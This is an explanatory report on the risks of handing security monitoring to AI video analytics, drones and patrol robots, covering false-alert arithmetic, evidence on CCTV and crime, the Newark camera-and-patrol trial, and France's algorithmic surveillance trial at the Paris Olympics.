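# Risks of Delegating Security Patrol and Monitoring to AI Systems

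## What is delegated, and how alarms are measured

Security patrol and monitoring is the work of watching a place, noticing when something is wrong and responding. Guards, camera operators and police officers used to do all of it. Organisations now hand parts of the work to machines, such as software that scans video for intruders or weapons, microphones that pick up gunfire, robots that drive around car parks and drones that take off when an alarm sounds. Delegation means giving a machine a task or decision that used to belong to one of those people. *Automation* (2003), a US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, similarly defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human formerly did.

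"Independently" is ambiguous in that definition, because a machine may do one part of a guard's job with nobody involved and play no role in the next. Asking which steps a security system performs autonomously is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole system is autonomous.

### The steps of guarding

A guard on a night shift at a warehouse watches the yard (observe) while a camera saves the footage (record). She notices someone by the fence (detect), works out whether this is a burglar or a driver who has come back for his phone (interpret), and radios the control room (alert). A colleague there checks the footage before anyone acts (review). Someone may then speak to the person over a loudspeaker, send a guard or the police, shut the gate to block the way, or, in the worst case, use force.

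Escalation means moving from one response to a more serious one, and mistakes do more harm the further it goes. The colleague loses only a few seconds at a screen to a mistaken detection, but calling the police by mistake can put armed officers in front of someone who has done nothing wrong.

In research on human-machine systems, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give a coarser version of this chain. They sort the functions a machine can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying out the action. One system can automate each class to a different degree, as security products do.

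Between 2023 and 2025, French law allowed a trial of software that analysed live video from fixed security cameras at large events, including the Paris Olympics. The software checked the video for a short list of situations, such as a person entering a closed area, and raised alerts automatically. Staff handled everything after the alert. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), describes the software as a decision aid and in no case a substitute for the human.

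Patrol robots monitor a site by moving through it. Knightscope, an American company, sells its robots together with remote monitoring by people and a human security force, so the robots patrol and people take over when something requires judgment. In November 2026, Amazon's home-security company, Ring, announced a patrol robot for businesses, meant for areas that fixed cameras miss (Casiano, 2026, *Amazon's Ring launches flying security drones, patrol robots to guard homes, businesses*).

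Ring announced an indoor drone on the same day. When a Ring camera, sensor or alarm goes off, the drone flies itself to points the owner has already chosen and films what is there, according to McNeal (2026) in *Ring is launching a flying security camera to patrol your home*. The features McNeal lists are for reaching the spot and recording it. A drone at Deltona High School in Florida carries a siren, strobe lights and pepper gel for use against an attacker, and remote human pilots deploy it, according to Roebuck (2026) in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*. The school's drone is more dangerous than Ring's, but its owners have delegated less to it.

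Vendors are also developing AI tools for the middle of the chain, where a guard interprets what she sees. The trade notice *Ambient.ai unveils agentic physical security* reports that in August 2026 the software company Ambient.ai announced "agentic" tools, which the company says help security teams monitor and investigate.

### Why organisations delegate

The most obvious reason to delegate monitoring to AI is that there is far more footage than people can watch. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 security cameras, 20,000 in stations and 50,000 on trains. According to the Comité d'évaluation, a few dozen people watch them.

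People also miss much of what they are asked to watch for. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015), 42 professional camera operators and 31 novices watched a 90-minute video and looked for four types of behaviour. They caught half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Novices and generalist operators got worse as the session went on, but specialists performed steadily for the first hour and then improved, so fatigue cannot fully explain the misses. *Searching for threat*, by Howard, Troscianko and colleagues, cites laboratory work in which performance depended heavily on how many screens people monitored and how complex the pictures were. A machine that misses a third of intruders might still do better than the control room it replaces, but nobody can tell without knowing how many the control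 room missed.

Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, a student project page, estimates that staffing one guard post day and night takes four shifts and costs $220,000 to $570,000 a year in wages (8,760 hours at $25 to $65 an hour). The page also puts staff turnover at 100% to 400%, but it presents Knightscope's robots as the remedy, which is a reason to treat that figure with caution.

French transport operators see most intrusions onto their tracks at night, when automated monitoring would be most useful. But the Comité d'évaluation found the software markedly less effective in the dark, even with infrared cameras.

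Automated monitoring does not eliminate staff costs either. During the Cannes film festival, the town assigned nine municipal police officers to the software's alerts, with one on duty at all times. SNCF relied on staff already on duty. Parasuraman and colleagues had warned more generally that automation changes what people do and can give them new work to coordinate.

### False alerts, missed events and the base rate

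An alert is a message from the system that it has detected something its operators set it to look for. A false alert is one sent when the thing was not there, and a missed event is a case where the thing was there but the system sent no alert.

Counts of these errors mean little unless they are expressed as proportions, and different proportions can give very different impressions of the same system. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people or scenes that trigger an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. A system can have a very low false positive rate and still have very low precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the system examines.

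Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of real events that the system detects, and *f* for the false positive rate. Then:

**precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

The top line is the correct alerts. The bottom line is all alerts, correct and false.

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them carry a gun. The software detects 90% of the guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It raises 9 correct alerts, misses one gun, and wrongly flags about 100 of the 99,990 people without guns. A guard who answers one of these roughly 109 alerts has about an 8% chance of finding a gun.

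A vendor could truthfully describe this product as 99.9% accurate, since it sorts nearly all of the 100,000 people correctly. A system that never raised an alert would have an even higher accuracy, 99.99%, because it would be right about 99,990 of them.

If the software caught all ten guns, precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise precision to 47%. Even without either improvement, the software would have a precision of about 90% at a site where 1,000 of the 100,000 people carried guns, so precision at one site is a poor guide to precision at another.

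The argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. Even a detector that caught every attempt would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, precision falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. This last part was his opinion, and the break-in figures were assumptions, as he acknowledged, but the mathematics does not depend on either. He added that faster computers would produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders. Similarly, extra cameras on a quiet site record many more harmless scenes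 without increasing the number of burglars.

### Moving the threshold

Detection software generally scores how closely a scene matches what it is meant to detect, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold has to trade missed detections against false alarms. The following made-up figures compare a stricter and a looser setting for the hypothetical gun detector from earlier.

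| Threshold | Guns detected | Guns missed | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 5 | about 10 | about 33% |
| Original | 9 | 1 | about 100 | about 8% |
| Loose | 10 | 0 | about 1,000 | about 1% |

The strict setting has by far the best precision but misses half the guns. At the opposite extreme, as Axelsson notes, a detector can avoid all misses by flagging everything. A better detector can reduce both misses and false alarms, but for any given detector, someone has to choose one of these settings.

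Which row is best depends on what happens after an alert. If alerts go to a reviewer, who checks them before anyone acts, a thousand false ones take a great deal of staff time. If they go straight to armed police, even the strict setting sends officers to about ten innocent people.

Operators in the French trial mostly chose settings that produced few alerts. The Paris transport operator, RATP, set the speed that counted as a sudden crowd movement so high that the software raised no such alert during the Olympics. Cannes raised its thresholds after the film festival, and staff there called the drop in false alerts decisive. These choices were probably sensible for the people watching the screens, but they make the results hard to interpret, since a system with no false alerts may be a good detector or may have a threshold that nothing reaches. The Comité d'évaluation concluded that the crowd-movement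 function was difficult to assess for this reason.

### Correct alerts that help nobody

Another weakness of precision is that it counts an alert as a success whenever the target was present, even if staff don't need to act. If the software is set to flag people on the tracks, an alert about a maintenance worker walking there is correct but requires no response. The Comité d'évaluation separates technical false positives, where the software made an error, from operational ones, where it worked as configured but the result was of no interest to staff.

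It can be hard to decide whether an alert is false. If a suitcase stands alone on camera for a minute while its owner is just outside the picture, one could say that the alert was false because the bag was never abandoned, or that the software was right to flag it for a person to check. Under SNCF's own rule, a bucket or a broom was irrelevant and a closed bag might be relevant. An operator with a different rule would report a different success rate from the same video. One maintenance worker can also set off a string of alerts, so the totals depend partly on how long the software must wait before flagging the same scene again.

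A useful alert is a correct one that also requires staff to act. Usefulness depends on people as much as on software. SNCF did not use the system in stations where no one could respond in time, because an alert about a person crossing the tracks is worth little if the nearest guard is several minutes away.

### Missed events

Staff see false alerts on their screens, but the system has no record of the events it misses. To find those, people have to watch all the same video and compare what they see with the system's alerts, which is the work the software was supposed to save. The Comité d'évaluation asked more than once for checks on a sample of footage, but only some operators made them, and only occasionally.

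An episode at Vaires-sur-Marne, a Paralympic site outside Paris, shows how easily missed events can go unchecked. The software had flagged two police patrols entering a restricted area, but the police did not check whether it had missed any others until the committee asked. They then found that there had been only those two. SNCF reviewed incident reports and found no missed events of the relevant kinds, which is mildly reassuring, though this review could not find unreported incidents.

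Staff can get around this problem with staged tests, in which they leave a bag or walk into a closed area and see whether an alert follows. The committee also wanted such tests. They may be the only source of evidence for rare events, because a school where nobody brings a gun all year cannot learn from that year how many guns its detector would miss. The absence of an alert is also weak evidence. In the invented example, a person whom the software does not flag is almost certainly unarmed, but that was almost certain before the software was used.

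### The person who checks, and who answers

Most organizations that deploy these systems respond that a human reviews the alerts. Review helps if the reviewer actually judges the image, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can prevent this. A reviewer may approve a false alert because the software raised it, or overlook a real event because the software raised no alert.

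A reviewer can also fail in the other direction, learning from a run of false alerts to dismiss every alert. Experiments have examined both bias and workload. The French operators disagreed about what a reviewer should see. The software showed staff what kind of event it had flagged but did not mark it on the image. RATP would have liked the marking, while SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the image themselves, uninfluenced by the software.

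Any delegated system raises the questions of what it decides, how well it works, and who answers for the result. The last can be hard to settle from official records. During the French trial, the software flagged a person in a closed railway tunnel, an SNCF operator saw the offence on the live video, and a railway security team went out. The official record of the offence names the operator but does not mention the software. The Comité d'évaluation's explanation is that a human had observed the offence, which is reasonable when the alert was right. But if the alert had been wrong and the operator had accepted it, the same kind of record would have shown only a human error.

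## What cameras watched by people do to crime and to lawful behaviour

Whether a camera operator's job is worth handing to software depends partly on what the operator achieves. In *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of research on closed-circuit television (CCTV). They found that crime fell modestly where cameras were installed. The effect was largest in car parks, and larger where people watched the footage live. There is much less evidence on how the cameras affect people who are breaking no law.

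### Measuring the effect on crime

To measure the effect of cameras, researchers need to compare the change in crime where cameras were installed with the change in control areas, which did not get new cameras. In Sutton, a London borough, vehicle crime fell by 57% in three car parks in the year after cameras were installed. It also fell by 36% and 40% in two control areas, so most of the drop would probably have happened anyway. The example comes from *Effects of Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Crime* (Welsh and Farrington, 2008), an earlier version of the same review.

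The 2019 review included only evaluations that measured crime before and after cameras were introduced, in both the area with cameras and a control area. Cameras had to be the main measure under test, and the areas needed at least 20 crimes in the period before. Eighty evaluations qualified, and 76 were included in the meta-analysis, which statistically pooled their results. Crime figures from vendors of patrol robots, or from the police facial recognition pilot in Croydon, need the same kind of comparison to be good evidence of an effect on crime.

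Welsh and Farrington set out how to turn four crime counts into one number. Write *T* for the treated area and *C* for the control area. Then:

**relative effect size = (T before × C after) ÷ (T after × C before)**

A relative effect size of 1 means that crime changed by the same proportion in the area with cameras and the control area. A value above 1 means that crime fell more, or rose less, in the area with cameras. If crimes there drop from 100 to 80 while the control area stays at 100, the relative effect size is 1.25. Dividing 1 by 1.25 gives 0.8, a fall of 20% relative to the control area.

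Small counts make such a result very uncertain. If crimes occur at random, the variance of the logarithm of the effect size is the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. In the invented example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 1.87, so the data are consistent with anything from a 20% rise in crime to a 47% fall. Real crime counts fluctuate more than this assumption implies, and Welsh and Farrington widened their intervals to allow for it. Pooling many evaluations, with more weight on the more precise ones, narrows the range.

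Cameras can also change how much crime the police hear about. After Cambridge installed 30 cameras in its city centre, recorded crime fell by 14% there and by 27% in the control area, which made the cameras look harmful. But researchers also asked people in both areas whether anyone had insulted, threatened or attacked them, and the share who said yes rose by three percentage points in each. Welsh and Farrington conclude that the cameras may have had no effect on crime while increasing the reporting or recording of it. Software that spots more offences could look bad in police statistics for the same reason.

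### What the evaluations found

*CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023), an assessment of the review, reports an average relative effect size of 1.14 across the 76 evaluations, with a confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.22. Inverting the ratio gives a fall in crime of about 12%, with a plausible range of 7% to 18%. The College of Policing's guide to the evidence for British police, *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, puts the fall at 13%. The technical report gives 10.1% because it uses a conversion designed for odds ratios and assumes a particular number of crimes. Inversion seems more natural, since the ratio is calculated directly from crime counts.

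The effects behind this average differ widely between settings, as the College of Policing's summary below shows. A statistically significant result is one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Setting | Evaluations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | 37% fall overall; 5 evaluations found significant falls |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% fall overall; 5 found significant falls |
| City and town centres | 33 | No significant effect overall; 7 found falls and 3 found rises |
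| Housing complexes | 10 | 2 found significant falls |
| Public transport | 4 | None found a significant effect |

Vehicle and property crime each fell by 14%, and drug crime fell by 20%, though only six evaluations measured drug crime. Cameras had no significant overall effect on violent crime, which 29 evaluations measured, or on disorder, which few measured. An organisation that buys cameras to prevent assaults in a city centre therefore has the weakest evidence for both the crime and the setting.

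Results also differ by country. The 34 British evaluations had an average effect size of 1.26, or a fall in crime of about 21%. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance, in its summary of the review, reports no significant effect in the 24 American evaluations. Gaffney and colleagues note that about 86% of the variation between evaluations reflects real differences rather than chance. The average fall of 13% may therefore be a poor guide to what a manager can expect at a particular site.

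Assessors disagree about how far to trust the review. The College of Policing calls its evidence of an overall reduction "very strong" and considers that its methods rule out most forms of bias. Gaffney and colleagues rated it "low" using a standard checklist for systematic reviews, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in each evaluation. Both judgements are partly justified. The search was thorough and the rule about control areas excluded the worst studies, but a control area can still differ from a treated one in ways that nobody measured.

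Cameras also tend to be installed alongside other improvements. Crime fell by 34% in schemes that combined cameras with several other measures, such as lighting and fencing, but did not fall significantly where cameras were used alone or with one other measure. This could mean that cameras work best in combination, or that the lighting and fencing caused much of the fall.

The doubt is greatest for car parks, which have the best results. All six car park schemes in Welsh and Farrington's earlier review included measures besides cameras. Alexandrie's *Surveillance cameras and crime* (2017) was stricter, covering only seven studies, all randomised or natural experiments (where outside events determine who gets cameras). Its results were almost the opposite, with crime falling by 24% to 28% in public streets and urban subway stations but no effect in parking facilities, according to the Center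 for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places*. Seven studies are too few to overturn the findings of 76, but they make it hard to be confident that cameras alone protect parked cars.

Later work has added to these findings without settling the question. *Private Security and Closed-Circuit Television (CCTV) Surveillance*, published in 2020, came from the same team as the 2019 review. According to a summary by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, its main finding was that crime fell most in schemes that security personnel operated. The study drew on much the same evaluations as the 2019 review, so it is better read as a new analysis than as independent confirmation.

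*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Cities with more crime may buy more cameras, which would distort a simple comparison, so the study used the presence of local camera manufacturers to predict how many cameras a city would install. Cities with denser camera networks had significantly steeper falls in crime, especially crime visible in public. The method assumes that a camera factory affects crime only through cameras, which is debatable because industrial cities differ from others in many ways. Camera density also does not show who or what was watching.

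### Deterrence and the need for a response

The usual explanation for any fall in crime is deterrence. Someone thinking of breaking into a car decides against it because the camera makes them expect a higher chance of getting caught. This works only if they notice the camera and believe that somebody will see the offence and respond. The College of Policing lists several other ways cameras might reduce crime, such as drawing more passers-by to an area or helping staff reach incidents, but says the reviews tested none of them directly.

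Most of the prisoners Gill and Loveday interviewed in 2003 did not regard cameras as a serious threat and worried more about the police. Those who had been caught through footage took the risk more seriously. A deterrent that relies on appearances may also wear off. In Hartlepool, in the north of England, car thefts fell by 59% over two years in car parks with cameras and by 16% in those without, but the advantage shrank over time.

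Live monitoring ought to reduce crime, because it gives someone the chance to intervene. The 54 evaluations of active monitoring, in which a person watches a live feed, had an average effect size of 1.17, a fall in crime of about 15%. For passive systems, which only record for later use, it was 1.02, indistinguishable from no effect. This is the review's most relevant finding for software, which could in principle monitor cameras that now only record.

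However, comparing active with passive monitoring also partly compares Britain with other countries. Of the 34 British evaluations, 30 involved active monitoring and the other four did not specify the type. More than half of the active schemes were British, while none of the schemes known to be passive were. British schemes also did better on average, so some of the apparent benefit of live monitoring could come from other factors that made them more successful.

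Watching also achieves little if nobody responds to what the operators see. An evaluation of 13 English schemes, summarised by Gaffney and colleagues, found that control rooms often had no direct line to the police. Staff who saw a crime in progress could only call the public emergency number, where their call got no priority. In Oslo, operators stopped reporting street drug deals because the police were more interested in traffickers.

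### The Newark trial

The clearest test of adding a police response to camera monitoring took place in Newark, New Jersey. The police there had 146 cameras and two operators on each shift. When operators saw an offence, they entered it into the same dispatch queue as calls from the public, and urgent calls went first. Many incidents never reached the queue. One operator said she had not reported an incident "because by the time the radio car gets there they'll be long gone." Average weekly detections fell from about 27 in the system's early months to about two once it reached full size. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention programmes, the cameras had no significant effect on most measures of crime.

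Piza, Caplan and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol*, tried to remove both obstacles. They grouped 64 of the cameras into 38 areas, paired areas with similar levels of crime, and randomly chose one area from each of the 19 pairs for treatment. An additional operator watched only the treatment cameras and could radio the supervisor of two patrol cars directly, bypassing the queue. Those cars had no other calls to answer. In the control areas, operators and dispatchers worked as usual.

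The officers drove unmarked cars on a set route through both treated and control areas, so that the trial would not merely measure the effect of more visible police. The trial ran for 11 weeks in summer 2011, from Wednesday to Saturday between 8 p.m. and midnight.

Activity rose sharply. The operators reported 74 incidents, and officers took some action in 64 of them, or 86%. In the same areas a year earlier, there had been four detections and four police actions. The effect on crime is harder to judge. These are the numbers of calls to the police about each kind of crime during patrol hours, compared with the same hours a year before:

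| Type of call | Treated, before | Treated, during | Control, before | Control, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 40 | 25 | 21 | 34 |
| Disorder | 40 | 45 | 22 | 48 |
| Drugs | 17 | 41 | 21 | 44 |

After adjusting for earlier crime levels and the size of each area, Piza and colleagues estimated that the treatment reduced violence by 48% and disorder by 49%. It had no significant effect on drug calls. Disorder calls rose slightly in the treated areas, but this counts as a reduction because they more than doubled in the control areas.

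The researchers repeated the analysis for whole days and for the whole 11 weeks. Violence was 40% lower over whole days, and disorder was 41% lower over the full period. The other results for violence and disorder were also reductions, but not significant ones. Altogether, four of nine comparisons showed a significant reduction. There was no significant effect on violence or disorder in the 11 weeks after the extra operator and cars left.

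The trial was so small that, by the researchers' calculation, it had roughly a 30% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had wanted more patrol shifts, but Newark dismissed 167 police officers in budget cuts before the trial began. When a study this small finds a statistically significant effect, it tends to overestimate the effect's size, because only a large estimate can reach significance.

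The treated areas also started with almost twice as many calls about violence during patrol hours as the control areas. Unusually high or low counts often move back towards the average by themselves, which could explain part of the result. Randomisation and the statistical adjustment reduce this problem but cannot remove it when the counts are only a few dozen. A fall in violence is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but I would put little weight on the 48% figure.

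It is also unclear how the treatment worked. Of the 74 incidents operators reported, 55 involved drugs, yet violence fell and drug calls did not. Piza and colleagues suggest that interrupting drug deals may have prevented the fights and robberies around them without shutting down the market. That is plausible, but the trial could not test it.

### What Newark implies for software

The trial increased the human attention given to the cameras and also gave the operator a quick way to send police. No area received only the operator or only the police cars, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The researchers add that the experimental operators were new to the work and may have been more alert than colleagues who had done it for years.

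Software makes up for operators' limited attention, which might have helped in Newark, where 18% of the cameras produced no detections in their first year. But it does not shorten the dispatch queue. Newark's operators already saw offences that they did not report because no car would arrive in time, and automatic alerts sent to the same queue would have waited too. This trial therefore does not support expecting less crime in a city that replaces its operators with software but leaves its police response unchanged.

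The two cars could also follow up nearly every report because the operator sent so few. Software with the 8% precision of the hypothetical gun detector would have raised about 925 alerts to find the same 74 incidents, and someone would have had to sort through them, which is much of the operator's job. The 86% figure does not measure precision, because some of the incidents that led to police action may have been false alarms. Of the 64 police actions, 39 were arrests. In the other 25, officers detained someone for questioning or a warrant check but made no arrest.

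There are simpler ways to reduce an operator's load. Chicago's police chose a dozen or so camera locations to watch closely each day, and in Baltimore operators alerted narcotics and bicycle officers who were not tied to emergency calls. The College of Policing reports a suggestion from the 2019 review that hiring more operators or patrol officers may be more cost-effective than adding technologies such as gunshot detection. The review did not formally compare costs, so this remains a hypothesis, but a buyer of monitoring software should be able to answer it.

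### Displacement and spill-over

A fall in crime under the cameras is worth less if offenders commit crimes elsewhere instead. Criminologists call this displacement. It can also involve a change in the time, method, victim or type of crime, or new offenders replacing those who stop. But crime may also fall nearby if offenders do not know exactly where the cameras' view ends. Researchers call this diffusion of benefits.

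Testing whether cameras push crime elsewhere requires at least three areas: one with cameras, one next to it, and a control area further away. If crime falls in the area with cameras, rises next door and stays constant in the control area, the cameras have probably displaced it. If crime falls in both of the first two areas, the benefit has probably spread. In Burnley, in northern England, total crime fell by 28% in the area with cameras. The evaluation also found signs that the benefit had spread, except for burglary, which seemed to move elsewhere.

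According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 50 of the evaluations in the 2019 review looked for displacement of crime or spill-over benefits. Six found displacement and 15 found benefits. This is good evidence against the belief that cameras only move crime around. But it mostly concerns movement over short distances, and an evaluation too small to measure the main effect precisely is also likely to miss a few extra crimes in the next street.

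The Newark trial illustrates the difficulty. Piza and colleagues drew a ring about a block wide around each area and calculated a weighted displacement quotient. With *R* for crimes in the ring, and *T* and *C* as before, it is:

**quotient = (R after ÷ C after − R before ÷ C before) ÷ (T after ÷ C after − T before ÷ C before)**

When crime has fallen in the treated area relative to the control area, a positive quotient means that crime in the ring also fell relative to the control area, and a negative one means that it rose. A value below −1 means that displacement outweighed the gain. For violence during patrol hours, the quotient was 0.46, which suggests a spill-over benefit about half the size of the main effect. But calls about violence in the ring rose from 41 to 48, which counts as an improvement only because calls in the control areas rose faster.

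For disorder, the quotient was −1.09 during patrol hours and 1.34 over the whole 11 weeks. The first figure would mean that displacement cancelled the benefit, and the second would mean that the surrounding streets benefited more than the treated ones. The underlying counts are hard to reconcile, because calls in the surrounding streets rose from 72 to 203 during patrol hours but fell from 423 to 342 overall. Calls outside those hours would have had to drop from 351 to 139. Something unusual happened in those streets or in the records, so neither quotient deserves much confidence.

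Piza and colleagues point out that whether crime moves away from cameras probably also depends on the type of crime. A drug dealer may need to move only a few metres to leave the camera's view, and customers will follow. Someone who wants to hit another customer outside a bar is unlikely to go to another street and attack a stranger instead.

### Lawful behaviour

Cameras record far more lawful activity than crime, and people may change their lawful behaviour too. A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because someone is or may be watching, for example by skipping a protest or avoiding a meeting or person the authorities dislike. Crime statistics do not measure this effect. A square that becomes quieter after cameras are installed could have fewer robbers, fewer protesters, or both.

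The College of Policing reports that, in the evaluation of the 13 English schemes, cameras did not appear to make people more or less likely to use an area. This is mildly reassuring, but the result concerns the general public in town centres, car parks and housing estates, and would not reveal a change among the much smaller number of people who have particular reason to fear whoever is watching.

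*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) reports qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe on whether people change their behaviour because they fear what surveillance may lead to. Participants' accounts shared common themes, including consequences for freedom of assembly. *'I started seeing shadows everywhere'* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023) focuses on Zimbabwe and describes the chilling effects there as diverse.

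People's accounts of their own experience are stronger evidence than their answers to hypothetical questions. People asked in a survey whether cameras would keep them away from a march may not act as they predicted. Interviews about past behaviour avoid some of this problem and, unlike a count of the crowd, can reveal why people went or stayed away. But they still rely on memory and on people's own explanations, and they cannot establish how many people in a country have changed their behaviour or what those people would have done without surveillance.

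Researchers could measure conduct directly by comparing attendance at protests or meetings before and after cameras are installed, using control areas as in the research on crime. This is harder to do for attendance than for car theft. Governments may install cameras where they expect unrest, so places with more cameras could have more protests even if the cameras discourage people from attending. Fear can also spread well beyond the cameras' view, and if it reaches the control area, the comparison will understate the effect.

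The findings from Uganda and Zimbabwe also do not separate the effects of human and algorithmic watching, since Murray and colleagues describe the consequences of surveillance in general. Algorithmic watching might affect people more, because software can search every hour of footage for one face while an operator with 73 cameras cannot watch everything, or less, because some people may mind being watched by software less than by a stranger. To separate the effects, a study would have to keep the cameras and the possible consequences the same, vary only what people are told about who is watching, and record what they do.

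## Algorithmic video surveillance at the Paris Olympics

The official evaluation of the French video-analysis trial, published in January 2025, found that the software's alerts were correct far more often than they required staff to act.

### What the 2023 law allowed

Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, had bought video-analysis software before any law clearly permitted it. In July 2022 the national data protection authority, the CNIL, concluded that police use of such software on public streets needed a specific law, because it changed both the degree and the nature of surveillance there. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the 2024 Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed such use in an experiment that would end on 31 March 2025.

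The software could be used only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. It could cover venues, their surroundings and the public transport serving them. A government decree listed the eight things it could look for: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, intrusion into a closed area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density, and fires.

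The law banned facial recognition and all other biometric identification, and it barred users from connecting the software to other files of personal data. The software could flag an abandoned bag, but nobody was allowed to use it to find the bag's owner. A person had to decide what to do about each alert, and an alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about an individual.

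The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, upheld article 10 in May 2023 because of these limits. Each use needed permission from a prefect, the state's local representative, for up to a month at a time. The law allowed the prefect to withdraw permission once the reasons for it had gone, but the Council added the condition that the prefect must then do so immediately.

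The new law was in some ways a step back for the transport operators. SNCF and RATP had joined a European project, Prevent, whose software searched for the owners of abandoned objects by clothing colour and general shape. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the two operators cancelled tests planned for 2024 because the law did not provide for such searches.

The interior ministry then narrowed the experiment further. It gave up the option of analysing drone footage because it judged the technology immature, and it excluded software that keeps learning while in use.

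### Who used it and how they set it up

The four users (the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the town of Cannes) did not choose their own software. Five competing products were tested at the national metrology laboratory on video that the ministry had prepared. Price counted for 40% of the final score and test performance for about 37%.

Wintics won the contracts for the Paris region and for transport, so the police, SNCF and RATP all used its product. Cannes used one from Videtics. No other town took part, so the two products can't be compared fairly, because any difference in results could come from the software, the streets or the people watching the screens.

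By the end of 2024, the users had run the software at about 30 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. SNCF and RATP each analysed footage from up to 300 cameras at once, the police from up to about 190, and Cannes from 17.

Before each use, someone had to calibrate the software camera by camera. This meant choosing which events to look for, drawing the detection zones on the image, and setting thresholds such as the number of people per square metre. An interior ministry official had to supervise. Cannes spent four days calibrating before its film festival. SNCF took almost two weeks before its first events, while the police's first calibration runs lasted less than three days. RATP spent ten days before the Olympics and none before the Paralympics, presumably because it could reuse its settings.

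The users also organised review differently. SNCF sent alerts to its ordinary video staff, who could check them on any of 11,000 station cameras. RATP put its reviewers in a separate room. If they thought an alert might be real, they called the security control room, which decided whether to send anyone. The control room therefore never saw most of the false alerts.

### How many alerts were correct, and how many were useful

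The committee found performance broadly satisfactory for intrusion, direction of travel and crowd density. Performance was uncertain for crowd movements, which produced very few alerts, uneven for abandoned objects and weapons (only Cannes tested weapons), and very poor for fires and fallen people.

The table gives the counts for RATP and for SNCF's abandoned-object alerts. The last column gives useful alerts as a share of all alerts.

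| User and task | Correct | False | Useful | Precision | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 11 | 79% | 0.7% |
| RATP, crowd density | 305 | 41 | 1 | 88% | 0.3% |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 2 | 22% | 1.0% |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 102 | 168 | 21 | 38% | 7.8% |

About four in five of RATP's intrusion alerts were correct, but only one in 140 was useful. Even without the 324 false alerts, only 11 of the remaining 1,222 (0.9%) would have been useful, so better detection would change little. Most of the wasted effort came from correct alerts that required no action, such as those about maintenance workers.

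With abandoned objects, by contrast, the software itself was often wrong. Without its false alerts, the share of SNCF's alerts that were useful would have risen from 8% to 21%, which a control room might well find worthwhile. SNCF did better than RATP on this task with the same product, possibly because their cameras, thresholds or rules about what counts as abandoned differed. The comparison is rough, since RATP had only 42 correct alerts.

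Cannes had far more alarms than it could handle. During the 13-day film festival, its 17 cameras produced 37,194 alarms, or one every 30 seconds day and night, for a single officer on duty. The police processed 25,639 of them, none of which needed an officer on the ground, and left the other 11,555 unprocessed. These figures don't show how many alarms were false, but an officer who gets two a minute cannot examine each one properly.

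The town did better later in the year, at a music awards show, a marathon and the Christmas market. It had learned from the festival how to calibrate the cameras, and it raised the thresholds. Two officers were enough for these events, compared with nine for the festival, partly because the hours were shorter.

The Paris police used the software cautiously at the Olympics, running it at most of their sites on fewer than ten cameras and for one to three tasks. They took it more seriously at the Paralympics, training about 20 more operators for a dozen sites. Even so, *Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a review for the Senate's law committee, counts only one occasion in the whole experiment when an alert led the Paris police to intervene on the ground. It counts seven for SNCF, mostly for intrusions, and mentions none for RATP or Cannes.

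In one of the SNCF cases, the software flagged a person on the tracks in the Eurostar area of the Gare du Nord. A video operator alerted station security, and the police caught the person further along. The system was meant to work this way, but such cases were rare.

By January 2025 the four users had committed about €886,000 to the software contracts. SNCF's share was about €238,000, or €34,000 for each of its seven interventions, excluding staff time. Dumont and de La Gontrie object that interventions are not the only measure of success, because an alert can also help an operator rule out a danger. That is a fair point, but ruling out a danger is worth much less when the software itself raised the suspicion.

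The Olympics may also have been a poor test of the software's benefits. Police, soldiers, transport staff and private guards were present in exceptional numbers, and they were likely to notice trouble before the software detected it. The committee found the software more useful at ordinary events and at Vaires-sur-Marne, where the police used it to monitor closed areas on the far bank of the river. This suggests that the software is most useful where few people are watching, provided someone is near enough to respond.

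### Why the software made mistakes

Many errors came from how the software used the camera image. Detection zones are drawn on a flat image, so someone standing between the camera and a closed area can appear to be inside it. The committee lists perspective among the causes of error. RATP's cameras hang no more than 2.7 metres above the floor, and a low angle makes such overlaps more likely. Rain and reflections also caused problems.

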